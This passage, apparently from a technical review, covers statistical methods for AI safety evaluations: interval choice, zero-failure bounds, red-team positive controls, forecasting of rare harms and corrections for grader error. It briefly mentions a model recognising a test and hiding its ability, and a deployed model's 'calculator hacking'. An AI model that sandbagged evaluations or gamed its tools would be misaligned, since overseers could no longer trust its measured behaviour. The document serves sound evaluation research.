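For a safety claim, it also matters whether an interval that misses the true pass rate lies above or below it. Suppose the true rate is just under 69.9%. A 20-item test will produce 18 or more passes about 3.5% of the time, and each time the whole Wilson interval will lie above the true rate, making the system look safer than it is. Clopper-Pearson limits this kind of miss to 2.5% for every true rate. Wilson is the better default for describing a score, but Clopper-Pearson's 10% extra width is acceptable when somebody will approve or reject a system based on the interval's lower end.

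### The dispute with Miller

Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluation scores in general. He argues that the central limit theorem applies to any score with finite variance and "a large number of questions", and he considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. This advice suits the tests of 1,000 or more questions that he wants people to build.

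Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items. With 900 passes in 1,000, it gives 88.1% to 91.9% and Wilson gives 88.0% to 91.7%. They and Miller disagree about smaller tests. One of Miller's examples is a 164-question coding test with a score of 83.6%, where switching to Wilson would move each end of the interval by less than one percentage point. His formula is unreliable at 20 questions, and his paper gives no separate advice for tests that small.

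Bowyer and colleagues argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples, so nobody needs to decide whether n is large enough. They put "a few hundred" in their title to avoid suggesting a fixed cut-off. SciPy, a standard Python library, computes both the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals.

They have the better argument, particularly for safety scores, because a large n does not make the normal approximation accurate when failures are rare. With 3 harmful answers in 1,000, the normal interval for the harm rate is −0.04% to 0.64%, while the Wilson interval is 0.10% to 0.88%. The normal interval's upper end is more than a quarter below Wilson's, even though the test meets Miller's recommended size. The agreement about thousands of items therefore holds only if passes and failures are both reasonably numerous.

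### How much the prior matters

Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior so that the benchmark results determine the error bars. This is their answer to the usual objection to Bayesian intervals, that the evaluator's prior can largely determine the result, especially when there is little data to outweigh it. They also warn against priors based on subjective expectations, which can narrow an interval but often rest on unreliable information.

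A uniform prior still has some influence, equal to that of one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure. Repeating the calculation with the *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), shows how much the choice of prior affects the result. This prior is also a standard choice, but it carries half as much weight and favours rates near 0% and 100%.

| Result | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 69.6% to 97.0% | 71.6% to 97.9% |
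| 20 of 20 | 83.9% to 99.9% | 88.3% to 100.0% |
| 22 of 50 | 31.1% to 57.8% | 30.9% to 57.8% |

The choice of prior barely changes the interval for 22 of 50 and moves the interval for 18 of 20 by at most two points. For 20 of 20, it moves the lower end by more than four points. Neither prior is wrong, so an evaluator with a perfect or nearly perfect score should report both intervals.

A strong prior can outweigh the new data. Suppose a developer adds 98 passes and no failures from an earlier version of the system to the uniform prior, making it Beta(99, 1). A result of 18 of 20 then gives an interval of 94.1% to 99.5%, entirely above the observed 90%. Even a clearly failing result of 22 of 50 would give about 74% to 87%. When an interval excludes the observed score, the prior and the new data conflict, and the developer should question whether the earlier results still apply.

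### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the number of passes and failures and on how readers will use the interval.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Describing a pass rate, at any n | Wilson |
| At least about 30 passes and 30 failures | Wilson or the normal approximation; they nearly agree |
| A decision that depends on one end of the interval | Clopper-Pearson |
| Readers want a probability for the true rate | Beta posterior with a stated prior, and a second prior as a check |
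| No failures, or no passes | A one-sided bound; never the normal approximation or the bootstrap |

The figure of 30 is a rule of thumb. With 30 harmful answers in 1,000, the normal interval is 1.9% to 4.1% and the Wilson interval is 2.1% to 4.3%, a difference that would change few decisions.

No interval method makes a very small test informative. For 3 passes in 3 items, the Wilson interval is 43.8% to 100% and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 29.2% to 100%. Evalstats, the software package from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports no statistics below 15 items. An evaluator with fewer items can still report the counts and a Clopper-Pearson interval, so that readers can see from its width that they shouldn't rely on the score.

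The evaluator should choose the interval method before the run, along with the claim and the sample size. Suppose a developer must show a pass rate of at least 85%, and the system passes 20 of 20. The normal approximation and the Jeffreys prior give a lower bound above 85%, while Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and the uniform prior give one below it. A developer who chose the method after seeing the score could get either verdict.

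## Reporting zero or very few harmful responses

Suppose two developers both report that "no harmful outputs were observed." The first tested 50 prompts and the second tested 2,100. The highest harm rate compatible with the first result is about 40 times the highest rate compatible with the second, but readers can't know this unless both developers report n.

### The rule of three

If the true harm rate is p and the trials are independent, each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

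p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and the bound is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this *rule of three* in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, but only for samples above 30. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

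| Harmful answers / trials | Exact upper bound | 3/n | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 1 in 17 |
| 0 / 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 1 in 174 |
| 0 / 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 1 in 701 |

The bound is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit. The two-sided version replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives 0.71% for 0 of 520, so a report has to state which one it uses. Both are upper confidence limits, not estimates of the harm rate, which may be far lower or zero.

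A similar rule works when a large test produces one, two or three harmful answers: the one-sided bound is about 4.7/n, 6.3/n or 7.8/n, respectively. One harmful answer in 520 therefore gives a bound of 0.91%, not much higher than the 0.57% for a clean test. A developer who patches the model after that one failure and reruns the same 520 prompts can't claim the 0.57% bound without testing on new prompts, because the patch was aimed at the old ones.

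Upper bounds are poor inputs for further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. Suppose a developer tests ten kinds of request that are equally common in use, and finds no harmful responses in 300 answers to each. Averaging the ten bounds gives an overall bound of 1%, but pooling the results as 0 of 3,000 gives 0.1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly warns that deliberately cautious bounds may backfire in later predictions and decisions, and recommends a full posterior distribution based on all available information.

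Some calculations need a single non-zero number. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) had to divide one harm rate by another, so it replaced each observed rate k/n with (k + ½)/(n + 1). For 0 harmful responses out of 520, this gives about 0.1%.

### How many clean trials are enough

The same formula gives the number of trials needed to make a harmful model unlikely to pass a test. For a model with harm rate p to have less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). That is 299 trials for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and about 300,000 for 1 in 100,000.

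A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 100,000 dangerous requests has a 98% chance of giving no harmful responses on a test of 2,100 such requests. If its users make a million requests of the tested kind each day, it will still give about ten harmful responses a day. The harm rate doesn't apply to ordinary requests, such as those about recipes or homework, but a product with a billion requests a day reaches that million if only one request in 1,000 is of the tested kind.

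A single harmless answer to a prompt also doesn't show that the prompt is safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

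### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change a reader's mind. The measure is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the harm rate is elevated, divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable. A reader multiplies the odds of "elevated" by this ratio. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate p, so for n clean trials the ratio is

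( (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) )ⁿ

With 520 clean trials and an elevated rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.073, so a reader who initially gave the elevated rate a 50% probability would lower it to about 7%. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability only falls to 44%. A clean result from a test of fixed size therefore provides less evidence when the harm is rarer.

Kaur turns this into a table of claims, with the number of clean trials that each one needs.

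| Claim | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the harm rate | any n | any n | any n | any n |
| Odds of the elevated rate halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance that a model with this rate passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

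Evaluators can use the table without knowing the true harm rate. They choose the column for the rate they want to rule out and the row according to how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule requires evidence that cuts those odds by a factor of 100.

Kaur argues that no affordable test can provide the required evidence if the harm rate is low enough. With at most 100,000 trials, a test cannot even halve the odds of an elevated rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumed budget. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, but most were ordinary use, and prompts written by weapons experts would cost far more.

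### One failure against a clean result

An elevated rate p makes a harmful answer twice as likely on any one trial, so one harmful answer in n trials has a likelihood ratio of 2 × ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ⁻¹. Kaur compares the size of this update with that from a clean result. They are equal when p is about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 trials. If p is lower, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result.

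Kaur also concludes that when the elevated rate is above 0.13%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure and outweighs it. The arithmetic is right, but the wording could mislead, because the two results support opposite conclusions only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. Above that, both favour the acceptable rate, and the clean result favours it more. For example, an elevated rate of 1% would produce about five failures in 520 trials, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. The calculation therefore gives a developer no reason to dismiss a serious failure found outside the test.

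To assess whether a model can produce a dangerous answer at all, Kaur gives a reproduced failure a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the finding is a false positive. If ε is 5%, the failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce such an answer by 20. If the behaviour is rare, a test that finds no failures barely changes those odds.

### The assumptions behind these numbers

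The table depends heavily on the assumption that the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate. If the elevated rate is 1%, cutting its odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials when the acceptable rate is 0.5%, but only 230 when it is zero and 2,281 when it is 0.9%. With the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate, a single failure can at most double the odds of the elevated rate, whereas it could multiply them by ten if the acceptable rate were a tenth of the elevated one. Evaluators should choose both rates for their own case. The rule of three doesn't need an acceptable rate, so it is easier to defend as the headline figure.

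All these calculations also assume that the trials are independent. If the 520 prompts are 52 requests reworded ten times each, and the model always responds the same way to all ten versions, the upper bound is 5.6% rather than 0.57%.

The harm rate in the formulas is the rate measured under a fixed scoring rule. If the grader misses half of all harmful answers, finding none in 520 responses gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on the actual harm rate. Kaur notes that a stricter rule, which also counts borderline answers, raises the measured rate and may make a rare category frequent enough to test. Any claim based on that rate then covers borderline answers as well.

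The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found clear differences. Some difference is to be expected because the prompts imitate attackers, and Kaur acknowledges that nobody has published a large collection of real attacks for comparison.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, including XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and a 2,100-question part of SafetyBench. Seven of them have at least 299 prompts, which is enough to make zero harmful responses unlikely if the model's true harm rate is 1 in 100. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes 2,995 prompts, and none of the suites has that many. A model with that rate would give no harmful responses on StrongREJECT 73% of the time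 and on AdvBench 59% of the time.

The audit measures only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates and didn't test any models. Two of the suites can't show that a model refuses dangerous requests, whatever their size, because the 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that test for excessive refusal and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. Kaur's summary that current suites are "several orders of magnitude short" for rare harms is too broad. By the 5% standard, the largest suite needs 14 times as many trials for a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and 143 times as many for 1 in 100,000.

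### Red-team campaigns and positive controls

A red-teamer who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer has run one trial, because the attempts depend on each other. Kaur says a second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. If five campaigns of 100 prompts each all fail, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 45%. Counting them as 500 trials would give 0.6%, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

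A failed campaign can still be much stronger evidence than a refused prompt. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by the likelihood ratio (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In Kaur's invented example, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, so one failed campaign divides those odds by nine. At an elevated rate of 0.1%, a fixed test would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much.

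If q₀ were 85% instead, even five failed campaigns would cut the odds less than eightfold. A failed attack is therefore informative only if the attack succeeds at different rates on safe and dangerous models, however high its overall success rate.

To measure q₁, the evaluator needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous capability. The red team attacks it with the same methods, time and grader that it uses on the model under test. If the team draws out the capability in only one of ten campaigns against the control, its failure against the model under test is weak evidence that the capability is absent, because the team usually fails even when the capability is present. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

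The control result needs an interval too. Nine successes in ten campaigns give an estimated q₁ of 90%, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 55%. At that lower value, with q₀ still at 10%, a failed campaign only halves the odds of danger. Kaur considers q₀ even harder to measure than q₁ and suggests using an upper limit for it, which understates the evidence. If a new model recognises the test and hides its ability, the control can't correct for that, and the measured q₁ will be too high.

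### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test. The method uses each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to that prompt shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually produce no harmful answers in a test, but each answer to it is a million times more likely to be harmful than an answer to a prompt with a probability of 1 in a billion.

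The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

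A straight line on this scale means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has been multiplied by 0.75, from 4 to 3. Two more tenfold increases take it to 2.25 and then 1.69, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 is 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2%.

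Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written prompts designed to get instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological tasks. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low.

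The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it doesn't count the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

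The forecast depends on the line staying straight far beyond the tested prompts. Jones and colleagues justify this with extreme value theory, which describes the maximum of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this scale. They argue for this shape by analogy with how language models improve with more training, but don't prove that it applies. They also assume that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution, which would be false if attackers adapted to the model.

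In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out that the forecast can be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that real users send. They tried the method on eleven open models with 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. These forecasts used only 44 prompts each, and the score was the probability that the answer began with an offensive word, which is a poor measure of harm.

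The method can err in either direction. In a related experiment on one of these models, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a deployment ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 25,000. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the error with a fixed safety margin. It is better to hold back most of the prompts and check whether a forecast from the rest predicts the highest score among those held back.

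Estimating the elicitation probabilities can itself take thousands of answers per prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, and collect answers from the altered version. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights. They also report reliable forecasts for unseen prompts, but the test was easy because the unseen set was only about twice the size of the test set, and a random split put rewordings of the same requests in both.

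### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid the assumption about the tail by counting failures in a very large sample. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and have the new model write the next answer. They aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at a rate of at least about 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would require about 100,000 conversations with no failures.

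Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers and later found in 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in the software tools available to the model, and a larger sample would not have fixed it. Averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

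## Related prompts, repeated samples and grader errors

The interval formulas assume independent trials and correct grades, and many safety tests violate both assumptions. Evaluators often build a large test by rewording a few requests, and they often have a language model grade the responses. Related prompts make the interval too narrow, and grader errors also shift the score.

### Why ten rewordings are not ten trials

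Suppose an evaluator writes 40 template requests and words each one in ten ways, for 400 prompts. A chatbot gives 12 harmful answers, a harm rate of 3%. If it refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the other nine, so the evaluator learns less from each extra version than from a new request.

The *design effect* is the factor by which related items inflate the variance of a score:

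design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of items in a group. The *intra-cluster correlation* ρ is the correlation between the results of two items from the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all items in a group always give the same result. The formula comes from the variance of the sum of one group's results, which contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ times a variance.

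The *effective sample size* is the number of items divided by the design effect. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 400 prompts carry as much information as 143 independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.8, from 0.85 to 1.43 percentage points. The Wilson interval widens from 1.7%–5.2% with n = 400 to 1.2%–7.3% with n = 143.

Writing more versions of the same templates soon adds little. With 20 versions of each of the 40 templates, the 800 prompts are equivalent to 167 independent ones, and more versions can't raise that above 40/0.2 = 200. Adding 40 new templates, for 80 with ten versions each, also gives 800 prompts, but these are equivalent to 286 independent ones.

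### The clustered standard error

An evaluator who has the results doesn't need to estimate ρ separately. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which social scientists developed for surveys and experiments with grouped data:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group. Here s is an item's score and s̄ is the average score. If items in a group tend to be harmful together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

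A shorter calculation uses the number of harmful answers in each group. It subtracts the number expected from the overall rate, squares the differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by n. In the example, the expected number is 0.3 per template. If the 12 harmful answers came from four templates with three each, the sum is 4 × 2.7² + 36 × 0.3² = 32.4, and the standard error is √32.4 / 400, or 1.42 points, almost the same as the result for ρ = 0.2. If they came from only two templates with six each, the standard error would be 2.07 points.

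The formula can also give a smaller standard error than the simple one. If 12 harmful answers come from 12 different templates, it gives 0.72 points instead of 0.85. Rewordings of a request are probably at least as alike as unrelated requests, so the smaller figure is probably due to chance, and the evaluator should report the simple 0.85.

In 2024, Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three ability tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same school maths questions in ten languages. The last column below follows from squaring the ratio.

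| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE / simple SE | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

MGSM is the closest of the three to a set of reworded prompts, and its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. For DROP, ρ is above 0.5. These are old results on ability tests, so an evaluator can't use these values for a refusal test, but they make it hard to defend assuming that ρ = 0.

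### Few groups or few failures

The clustered standard error still relies on the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated evaluations with grouped questions and found that its intervals contained the true rate too rarely when there was little data. This is expected because the formula estimates the variation between groups only from the groups in the test, so a test with five templates provides just five numbers. If there are no harmful answers, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as the simple formula does.

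Their remedy is a *hierarchical model*, which gives each group its own harm rate and assumes these rates come from one shared distribution. They use a Beta distribution with mean θ, the overall harm rate, and a second parameter d that controls how similar the groups are. The number of harmful answers in each group follows a *beta-binomial* distribution, in which ρ = 1/(1 + d). They draw thousands of pairs of θ and d from a prior and weight each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts. The credible interval is the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ.

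This was the only method in the test with the right coverage at every sample size, but the test favoured it because the simulated data again came from its own prior. The prior for d is also strong, giving a 98% probability that ρ is above 0.2 and a median ρ of 0.59. With 40 templates the data can outweigh the prior, but with five the prior will largely determine the interval's width. An evaluator should repeat the calculation with a prior that allows weaker correlation.

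The beta-binomial distribution also gives an upper bound on the harm rate when a test finds no harmful answers. For 400 independent prompts, the one-sided 95% bound would be 0.75%. With ρ = 0.2, the bound is 1.4%, the harm rate at which there is a 5% chance that none of the 40 groups of ten produces a harmful answer. Using the effective sample size of 143 in the formula for independent trials gives 2.1%. Kaur advises against this shortcut for Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are defined only for a whole number of independent trials, and prefers a beta-binomial interval. A test with no harmful answers contains no information about ρ, so the evaluator has to take its value from earlier tests and should state it.

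### Counting prompts or counting answers

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group, and Miller warns against pooling them as if each were a separate trial. In the refusal test from the discussion of sample size, one prompt in ten has a 50% chance of a harmful answer and the rest have no chance of one. With 200 prompts and five answers each, the pooled formula uses n = 1,000 and gives a standard error of 0.69 points. The correct standard error for the wider population of prompts is 1.17 points, which the evaluator can get by averaging the five answers to each prompt and treating the 200 averages as the data. If the prompts are themselves rewordings of shared templates, each group should contain all the answers to every version of one template.

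Readers also need to know whether a published count refers to prompts or to answers. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 held-out prompts, and in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If that means 4 of 328 prompts, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful.

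The rate per answer matters more for a claim about deployment, because users receive answers, but nobody can calculate it exactly from the card. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, an attack disrupted the model in about half of its answers to one flagged prompt. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found none that reported the correlation between related items.

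### Correcting for the grader's errors

A grader can make two kinds of error. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags an answer that really is harmful, and its *specificity* is the probability that it passes an answer that really is harmless. If the true harm rate is θ, the share of answers it flags is on average

flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

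θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of 1,000 answers. The corrected harm rate is 0.02/0.87 = 2.3%, or about 23 harmful answers. The grader catches 21 of these but also flags 29 of the 977 harmless answers, so more than half of its flags are false. If the specificity were 0.95, false alarms would account for all the flags, and the corrected harm rate would be zero. At 0.94 the formula gives a negative rate, which an evaluator would have to report as zero.

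The correction can also raise a score, because this grader's flagged rate is too low when the true harm rate is above 23%. Below 23%, the flagged rate is too high. When harms are rare, specificity matters most, because nearly all the answers are harmless and the grader can wrongly flag any of them.

### The uncertainty of the human check

Nobody knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Evaluators estimate them from a *check sample* of answers that people have also graded, and the errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1:

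( f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ) / J²

Here f is the flagged rate, n is the number of machine-graded answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the check sample.

If the evaluator in the example measured the grader on 100 harmless and 100 harmful answers, the standard error of the corrected score is 2.07 points. Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes a slight adjustment for small samples, runs from 0% to 5.8%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 85% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of machine-graded answers would reduce the standard error only to 1.9 points. Checking more harmless answers would help more. The paper's allocation rule suggests about ten harmless answers for every harmful one here, which lowers the standard error to 1.64 points with the same 200 human grades.

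The paper tested the method in simulations with a much weaker grader, which correctly labelled 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. With 1,000 machine grades and 200 human ones, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

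A correct interval can still be too wide to be useful. The same 200 people-hours or dollars could instead cover human grading of 200 randomly chosen answers, without a machine grader. At a true harm rate of 2.3%, the standard error would then be 1.06 percentage points, about half that of the corrected score. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a machine grader is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and the harm rate is 3%, both must be above about 97%. They tried seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier to grade.

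### Combining human and machine grades

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human grades as the basis of the estimate and the machine grades to make it more precise. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the machine grades all of them. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate on all answers − machine rate in the sample)

Suppose the machine flags 5% of all 1,000 answers but 6% of the 200 that people also graded, and the people found 3% of those 200 harmful. The sample apparently has a slightly higher share of harmful answers than the full set, so the estimate should be a little below 3%. With λ = 1, as in the original version of the method, it is 2%. This equals the machine's 5% minus the 3 points by which its rate exceeded the human graders' rate on the 200 answers.

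A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance. If the machine grades are uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human rate. With the grader in the example, λ is about 0.41, which gives 2.6%.

The gain in precision depends on the squared correlation r² between human and machine grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives the number of human grades that would be equally precise without the machine:

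equivalent human grades = h / (1 − r²(1 − h/n))

where h is the number of human grades and n the total number of answers. In the example r² is 0.36, so 200 human grades are worth 280. The table compares the options for 1,000 answers with a true harm rate of 2.3%.

| Method | Human grades | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine score (2.7 points too high) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Correction, 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers checked | 200 | 2.07 |
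| Correction, 18 harmful and 182 harmless answers checked | 200 | 1.64 |
| Human grades only, random sample | 200 | 1.06 |
| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | 200 | 0.90 |

The raw score has the smallest standard error and is the worst estimate, since its bias is four times as large as that error.

Machine grades help less as harm gets rarer. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, r² is 0.75 at a harm rate of 20% but only 0.20 at 1%, because false alarms then outnumber real harms by three to one. The paper advises evaluators to aim for an r² of at least 0.4 and to drop the machine grades if r² is below 0.2, so this grader is barely worth using at a harm rate of 1%.

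### What the evalstats simulations found

The same paper, published in September 2026, tested prediction-powered versions of nine common significance tests in the evalstats package. For each test, it simulated more than 2,000 situations in which the compared systems were equally good but the grader was noisy, biased or both. The prediction-powered tests found a false difference about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. Tests on the raw machine scores found one much more often.

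High agreement between the machine and human graders didn't prevent false positives. In some simulations of pass-or-fail grading, the false-positive rate was about 37% even with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a grader with little random error but a slight bias toward one system produces a small, consistent difference in scores, which is statistically significant in a large test.

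A demonstration with real data used 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six language models graded every essay, and their average score agreed with trained raters well enough (a kappa of 0.66) that many researchers would have accepted it. The machine scores differed significantly between topics (p ≈ 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays did not. The corrected analysis, using 30 human grades per topic, also found no significant difference. When the author repeated it with 300 random samples of human grades, it found a difference in 5% of them.

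Evalstats gives no corrected results with fewer than 15 human grades, and the paper recommends at least 30 for each system or condition. Thirty is too few for rare harms. At a harm rate of 2.3%, half of all random samples of 30 contain no harmful answer. With the grader from the example, 38% contain no disagreement between the human and machine grades. In those cases the method treats the machine grader as perfect, so the evaluator would report the raw rate of 5% with a narrow interval. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests adding two invented answers to the human-graded sample, one false alarm and one missed harm. With 200 human grades, a sample without any disagreement is very unlikely.

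The method also requires that the answers for human grading be a random sample of all the answers. People who review only the flagged answers can count the false alarms but will never find the harmful answers that the automated grader missed. The evaluator also cannot use the same sample to improve the grader's instructions, because the grader would then look more accurate on those answers than it is on others.

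### When error rates differ between systems

Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Lee and colleagues favour the sensitivity-and-specificity formula because it lets an evaluator reuse an old check sample even if harm was more or less common there than in the new test. When they simulated this situation, prediction-powered inference was biased but the older formula was not. The advantage holds only if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets of answers.

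*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when a grader's error rates differ between models. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known solutions, and a third model, Mistral Large, graded them. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better than random grading. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw grades and 33 points lower (interval 19 to 49) after a correction that used one shared check sample. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

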